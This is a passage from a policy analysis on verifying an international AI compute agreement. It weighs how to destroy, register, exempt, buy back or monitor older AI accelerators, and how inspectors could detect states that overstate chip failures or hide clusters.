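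The treaty also specified how to disable each type of weapon. One method of destroying a tank required workers to remove the turret, disable the breech and cut through the gun barrel near it, among other steps. The remains were still recognizable as a particular tank. Accelerators could leave similar evidence if operators cracked each processor in a press instead of shredding hundreds together. Inspectors could photograph each broken processor beside its registry entry before it went to the smelter.

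Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains, outside the area the treaty covered, so witnessing destruction did not show what had happened to them. A state could likewise move accelerators to a hidden site before the first inventory, and no procedure for destroying declared chips would reveal them.

The IAEA faces a related question about when it can stop monitoring nuclear material. Under its standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons, monitoring can end once the material has been consumed, has been diluted until it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". A state can't end monitoring merely by calling the material waste. The IAEA has held that spent reactor fuel should remain under safeguards even after burial deep underground, because someone could later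 dig it up.

By the same reasoning, a broken A100 in a storeroom should stay in the registry, since a workshop might repair it. Removing it is easier to justify once someone has cracked the processor, because rebuilding the circuits would be harder than making a new chip, and the silicon is no more useful to a covert program than any other silicon. Plutonium in waste is different because a future method might make it cheaper to extract.

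### Overstated losses

A state could also divert chips by exaggerating how many fail. Suppose it has declared one million A100s and 5 percent fail in a year, but it reports 9 percent:

reported failures = 1,000,000 × 0.09 = 90,000

actual failures = 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000

working chips removed = 90,000 − 50,000 = 40,000.

Those 40,000 chips would provide about 12,600 H100e. At the 35 percent utilization and 95 percent running time assumed earlier, they could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4. If the state kept reporting the same false rate for five years and did not replace any declared chips, it would remove about 167,000 chips.

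A reported failure rate of 9 percent should raise suspicion immediately, because operators of modern A100 and H100 systems have permanently lost less than 1 percent of their chips a year. A more cautious state might report 1 percent when only 0.5 percent fail. That would still remove 5,000 working A100s a year from the declared stock, or about 1,580 H100e, nearly 100 times the capacity limit in the draft.

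Inspectors could first compare the state's reported failure rate of 9 percent with the 5 percent reported by other operators. Chance alone couldn't explain the difference. If a million chips each had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, the total would typically vary by only a few hundred from year to year, but the state has reported 40,000 more failures than a 5 percent rate would produce.

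Conditions in the data centers might explain an unusual failure rate, however. Assuming constant failure rates, the gap in six-year survival between the highest and lowest GPUs in the best-cooled part of Titan's cabinets corresponds to annual losses of about 8 percent versus less than 2 percent. Inspectors would have to compare chips of the same model and age under similar cooling and workloads. Even then, an unusual rate would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated.

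Comparing failure rates across sites within the country would make the deception harder to arrange. If the million chips were spread evenly over 100 data centers, the state could take 400 extra chips from each, but staff at all 100 would have to report false failures. Taking all 40,000 from ten sites would involve fewer people, but those sites would report that 45 percent of their chips had failed in a single year, compared with 5 percent everywhere else.

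Physical return is a much stronger check, because the state would have to hand over every chip it reported as failed. It would need 90,000 dead A100s but would have only 50,000. Handing over working chips to make up the difference would defeat the scheme's purpose. If it filled the gap with 40,000 substitutes, ten random identity checks would have a 99.7 percent chance of finding at least one.

Smaller lies would take more checks to find. If the state reported 5.1 percent instead of 5 percent, it could keep 1,000 extra chips, and about 2 percent of the chips it returned would be substitutes. Inspectors would need about 150 random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Or they could read the ID of every returned chip, which would take one inspector about 128 days at 400 a day.

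Chips that nobody can identify or find would remain the main uncertainty. If 1 percent of the 50,000 genuine failures left processors too damaged to identify, inspectors would have 500 doubtful cases a year. If the state used every one of those cases to hide a working A100, it would gain about 158 H100e a year, ten times the capacity limit.

The treaty on conventional forces dealt with a similar problem by limiting how much accidental destruction a state could count toward its required reductions. For each type of weapon, the limit was 1.5 percent of the holdings the state declared at signature. The same percentage of a million A100s would be 15,000 chips, or about 4,700 H100e, so a chip agreement would need a far lower cap. Inspectors could investigate claimed losses above the cap and keep counting those chips as functional until someone found them.

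## Whether to exempt, register, buy back or destroy older chips

Supervised destruction would do little good if the agreement exempted most old hardware. Governments could exempt, register, buy back or destroy older accelerators, and could choose differently for different chips.

| Policy | What a covert program could still use | Main cost | Who pays | How soon it could start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
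| Exempt chips below a performance floor | Any number of exempt chips | Almost none | Nobody directly | At once |
| Register every chip | Chips that nobody declared | Paperwork and inspections | Owners, dealers and taxpayers | Months for large owners, about two years for small clusters |
| Buy chips back into monitored sites | Chips whose owners won't sell, and a state's own hidden stock | Billions of dollars for a million A100s | Taxpayers | Once governments have the money and the sites |
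| Require supervised destruction | Chips that nobody declared | Lost use of the chips | Owners, unless governments compensate them | Once the parties agree on a method |

### Exempting slow chips

American export rules already set a performance floor at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The V100 is far below it, and the A100, at 4,992, is just above. If negotiators rounded the threshold up to 5,000, they would exempt every A100, equivalent to about 460,000 H100s.

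Exempting every chip below a performance floor ignores how many chips someone owns. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Matching their peak speed takes 127 V100s, which would cost about $7,600 without servers at the $60 bulk price that Cao and colleagues reported. The Oak Ridge supercomputer held 27,756 V100s, and such a floor would exempt them all. At 35 percent utilization, they could pass the draft agreement's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days.

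Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone could combine many small chips effectively, because communication delays and limited memory make each chip less useful than its peak speed suggests. This is a good argument about phones and laptops, but it is weaker for V100s, which data centers ran in servers with fast links. Old software would still slow down a program that used V100s.

Manufacturers can also design chips to fit under a floor. After the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, Nvidia made the RTX 4090D gaming card for China with a rating of about 4,700. Together, 54 of these cards match the rated performance of 16 H100s.

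A lower floor would cover such cards but also affect ordinary buyers. The think tank CNAS (2024) notes that the October 2023 rules required permission to export certain consumer graphics processors. CNAS (2023) expected more and more new products to exceed any fixed threshold as chips improved. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, avoids the problem by excluding consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. An agreement with the same exclusion would miss data centers full of gaming cards, like those that sold their 4090Ds in China in 2025.

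### Limiting total capacity

A limit on total capacity applies to the combined capacity of all the chips at a site or under one owner, so 127 V100s count the same as 16 H100s. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over any network. It also forbids owners from splitting clusters or rotating chips among sites to stay below the limit.

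Limiting the combined speed and memory of a group of chips takes much more inspection than setting a floor on each chip's rating. An inspector can look up a chip's rating on a data sheet, but has to enter a building to count the chips inside and then find out who controls them. Someone who owned 400 A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory each could divide them among thirteen buildings, with no more than 32 in each, and no single building would exceed the draft's limits on speed or memory. Inspectors would have to show that the chips were working together, or that someone had split them up to avoid the limits.

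If the limit applied to each owner instead, a cheater could evade it with thirteen front companies. An export rule that the United States issued in January 2025 and dropped that May had this weakness. It would have let each foreign company receive about 1,700 H100s a year under a license exception, with no cap on the country's total. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposed lowering the cap for each company, but officials would still have to check who owned the companies.

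Those checks might fall to agencies that already have too few resources. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the American export agency was struggling to enforce its existing checks in July 2026, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology.

Small clusters would also take the longest to find. The draft sets a 120-day deadline for registration, but the timetable that Scher and colleagues attach to it allows until the second year for clusters of 16 to 100 H100e. Many resold chips are likely to be in clusters of that size.

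### Registering every chip

Some registration could start before any treaty. CNAS (2025) argues that the American export agency could use its existing powers to require notice whenever controlled chips are exported, reexported or transferred to a new owner. This requirement would cover A100s but not V100s. Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections could also begin immediately if data centers let inspectors in.

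Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's chip rules, which include registration and government permission for resale, would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries to the 95th. Both guesses are rough, and they concern an industry that mostly sells new chips to large companies.

A fixed cost per chip would matter more for used hardware. Suppose it costs $100 to register a chip and check it occasionally. That is 0.25 percent of the price of a $40,000 H100 and 4 percent of the price of a $2,500 A100, but more than a $60 V100 is worth. The owner of a V100 would be tempted to throw it away or not report it. Registering all 1.47 million A100s would cost about $150 million.

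For V100s, it may be cheaper for governments to buy and destroy the chips than to register them. The middle case of the retirement forecast has 200,000 V100s, with a total capacity of about 25,000 H100e. Buying them at $60 each would cost $12 million, compared with $20 million to register them. Owners who still use their V100s would want more money, but even at ten times the price the total would be only $120 million.

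### What a buyback would cost

A100s are far more expensive. The component estimate that TechRadar reported for Core 4's racks comes to about $2,500 for each A100, while the asking price for the whole lot comes to about $6,200. For one million chips, or 315,000 H100e:

1,000,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 billion

1,000,000 × $6,200 = $6.2 billion.

Neither price comes from a completed sale, and both are probably too low for such a large program. In the middle case, owners release only about 700,000 working A100s by the end of 2030. A government that wanted a million before then would have to buy many from data centers still renting them out.

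An A100 that rents for $1.02 an hour earns its owner about $3,800 a year after running costs. An owner who expected three more years at that rate would give up about $11,400 by selling, or about $21,700 if the rent were $1.58 an hour. Buying a million chips at those prices would cost $11 billion to $22 billion.

A large buyer would also push up the price it pays. It could start by buying idle chips, but would then have to offer more to owners who still use theirs. The next table assumes three groups of owners.

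| Chips | Owner's situation | Lowest price the owner would accept | Cost at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Chips are idle | $2,500 | $0.5 billion |
| 300,000 | Chips will retire soon | $6,200 | $1.9 billion |
| 500,000 | Chips have three more years of rent | $11,400 | $5.7 billion |

The program would cost about $8.1 billion if the government could pay each owner the lowest price that owner would accept. But the government can't tell who would accept $2,500, and those owners have no reason to admit it. Offering everyone the price that the last group requires raises the cost to $11.4 billion.

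Some owners would hold out for a better offer. Every A100 the government bought would leave fewer for other buyers, so owners could reasonably expect prices to rise. Shortages can raise prices sharply. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card roughly quadrupled in price between its launch and October 2026, based on Clubic's report that the $59.7 million asked for Core 4's racks would have bought 29,865 of the cards at their launch price but only about 7,500 at October prices.

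Governments could discourage owners from waiting to sell by lowering their buyback offer every few months and banning unregistered chips after a set date. They could also force owners to sell. Scher and colleagues point to the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. Courts usually base compensation on market value and exclude any increase caused by the government's project, so an owner would gain little by holding out.

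Moving the chips to monitored sites without buying them would be much cheaper. Scher and colleagues suggest subsidized electricity as an incentive. Zeoli estimates that electricity for an A100 costs about $0.05 an hour. At that rate, fully subsidizing electricity for a million A100s would cost about $440 million a year. The sites would need about 810 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Neither version would do much about a government that hides its own chips, because that government would not offer them. Scher and colleagues rate storage and compensation programs as very useful for helping a country find its own clusters of 16 to 100 H100e, but only somewhat useful for showing other countries that it has found them all.

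A buyback is also hard to judge without an earlier count of what people own. After New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns in 2019, its police collected about 60,000. Estimates of the number in private hands had ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so nobody could tell how many were left. A government that registered A100s before buying them back would have a better idea of how many remained.

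### Destroying working chips

Destroying a million A100s would remove only about 1.6 percent of the 20.2 million H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's world total. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a case for dismantling all existing chips and the factories that make them, because a state that broke their proposed agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people could continue using existing AI, and because a milder agreement is easier to accept.

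Destroying only the old chips would not provide that delay, because the other 98 percent would remain. Destruction makes most sense for hardware that inspectors would struggle to monitor, such as broken boards in storerooms. An A100 in a monitored data center adds little risk, and its owner would lose about $3,800 a year if the agreement required destroying it. Destruction is also irreversible, so governments would be unwise to destroy working chips before trying to register them.

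### Access for universities and poorer countries

Strict rules would hurt people who cannot afford new hardware. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that the need for costly computing has marginalized academics and smaller companies. Used chips are one way to reduce that cost, but even Cao and colleagues' $22,000 cluster of V100s would exceed the draft's limit. Its owners would have to move it to a monitored site or shrink it, and the draft's memory limit would let them keep no more than 80 16-gigabyte V100s together.

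Private individuals may want such hardware too. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten said they would buy AI chips for home use if the chips were anywhere near affordable. A large buyback would raise their price, because universities and individuals would compete with the government for the same supply.

Scher and colleagues reply that remote access is not very burdensome, because many people already rent computers in the cloud. That argument is fair for a laboratory with a good internet connection that only needs to run programs, but weaker for researchers who study the hardware itself and for users in countries where connections are slow and expensive.

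Poorer countries might also have to rely on sites abroad. Oxford University researchers found in 2025 that only 32 countries had specialized AI data centers. Plan A would give middle powers a share of computing capacity in return for joining, according to Astral Codex Ten. A foreign supplier can withdraw access more easily than it can take back a chip, so these countries might reasonably ask for monitored sites on their own territory.

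### Electronic waste

Reusing chips also reduces waste. The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor 2024* estimates that the world produced 62 million metric tons of electronic waste in 2022 and that less than a quarter went through documented recycling. Peng Wang and colleagues projected in *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that generative AI would add 1.2 to 5 million tons between 2020 and 2030. They found that measures such as longer use and recycling could cut this by 16 to 86 percent.

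Old accelerators alone would add little to the world's electronic waste. Nvidia's eight-chip A100 server weighs about 120 kilograms, so a million A100s and their servers weigh about 15,000 tons, or 0.02 percent of the electronic waste produced in 2022. Most of that weight is in cases, power supplies and other parts that a covert program could easily buy elsewhere, so an agreement could let recyclers reuse these parts while inspectors dealt with the accelerators.

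Reuse does not always reduce carbon emissions. An A100 system needs about 1.3 kilowatts more than an H100 system for each H100e of capacity. If the chips run constantly, the extra electricity causes about 14 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions a day, at roughly the world average of 0.45 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Nvidia puts emissions from making a board with eight H100s at about 1.3 tons, or 164 kilograms per chip. Emissions from the A100s' extra electricity would exceed that in about two weeks. The environmental case for reuse is therefore stronger for a university that runs its chips occasionally.

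### Privacy

A registry would record who owns AI chips and where they are. A stolen copy could help thieves find the chips and show companies how much computing capacity their competitors have. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through computing power. They recommend excluding small-scale computing from such rules.

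Exempting small sales would protect most individuals, but a covert buyer could then assemble a cluster from many small purchases. As a compromise, dealers could report small sales under a coded customer number. The authority would add up each customer's purchases and ask for a name only when the total passed 16 H100e. The system would still need reliable identity checks, or one buyer could use several numbers.

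Astral Codex Ten argues that Plan A's rules would be no more intrusive than American rules on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and pharmacies to record each sale in a database. The post concedes that those rules cause doctors and patients a great deal of trouble, including missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. A university buying twenty used A100s would be in much the same position as those patients, so the comparison eases concerns about surveillance more than concerns about delays.

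### Adding monitoring to old chips

If inspectors could monitor old chips where they are, fewer owners would have to move or sell them. Baker and colleagues describe network taps and sensors that governments could add to existing hardware. The taps would copy the data that chips exchange, and the sensors would measure physical signs of activity such as power use. Inspectors would compare the results with the work the owner had declared. The strongest taps would need redesigned hardware around the chips, and the sensors would probably require a separate, trusted group of computers to rerun some of the work. Baker and colleagues designed both devices for operations with thousands of chips, so the devices may be too expensive for a small laboratory.

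Secure monitoring mechanisms may come too late for the A100. Scher and colleagues expect them to take two to five years to develop, and think that adding them to chips that are already tracked could take another one to two years. Work that began in 2027 would finish between 2030 and 2034. In the middle case, most A100s will have left their original data centers by the end of 2030.

A software update would be a faster way to add location checks. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for these checks, argues that this is possible because modern accelerators can already prove their configuration remotely. That may work for H100s, but not for V100s or most A100s, which lack the necessary key. Owners could also refuse the update. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with essential security patches, but they expect this to work mainly on individuals rather than state programs.

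Physical restrictions on networking are more practical for old hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes building chips that limit how many others they can connect to. Inspectors could limit old servers in a similar way by removing their fast network cards and sealing the empty slots. In the earlier example of fifty A100 servers, giving each server only a single slow card cut utilization to about 5 percent. A university could still use each server on its own for inference or small experiments.

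Someone would have to check the seals. Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic among the possible methods for checking declared sites. Equipment that cost $1,000 per server would add $125 per chip to a server with eight A100s. In a server with eight V100s worth $60 each, the same equipment would cost about twice as much as the chips.

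### Leasing and take-back for new chips

An agreement could require manufacturers to lease new chips, or to take them back when customers no longer want them. Under a lease, the manufacturer would still own each chip, and the customer would have to return it by a set date. If a chip didn't come back, the manufacturer would know its serial number and who had it last.

Leasing and supply on condition of return both have precedents. IBM only leased its data-processing machines for decades, until a 1956 antitrust settlement required it to offer them for sale as well. Russia supplies fuel for Iran's Bushehr nuclear reactor on condition that Iran returns the spent fuel.

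Customers would probably pay for take-back through higher prices or a deposit. A refundable deposit of $5,000 on each H100 would give most companies a good reason to return their chips. A state that kept 1,000 of them would forfeit only $5 million, so deterring it would also require the threat of an investigation. Returns would also provide less assurance where a government controls both the customer and the manufacturer, as China's could with Huawei's chips.

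A take-back program could harm the same buyers as a buyback. A manufacturer that controlled the supply of used chips could scrap working ones to protect sales of new ones. An agreement could require the manufacturer to offer working chips first to approved universities and small companies, with each new lease recorded in the registry.

None of this would help with chips that manufacturers have already sold. A chip leased in 2028 for six years would come back in 2034, by which time nearly all of today's A100s and H100s will have been retired.
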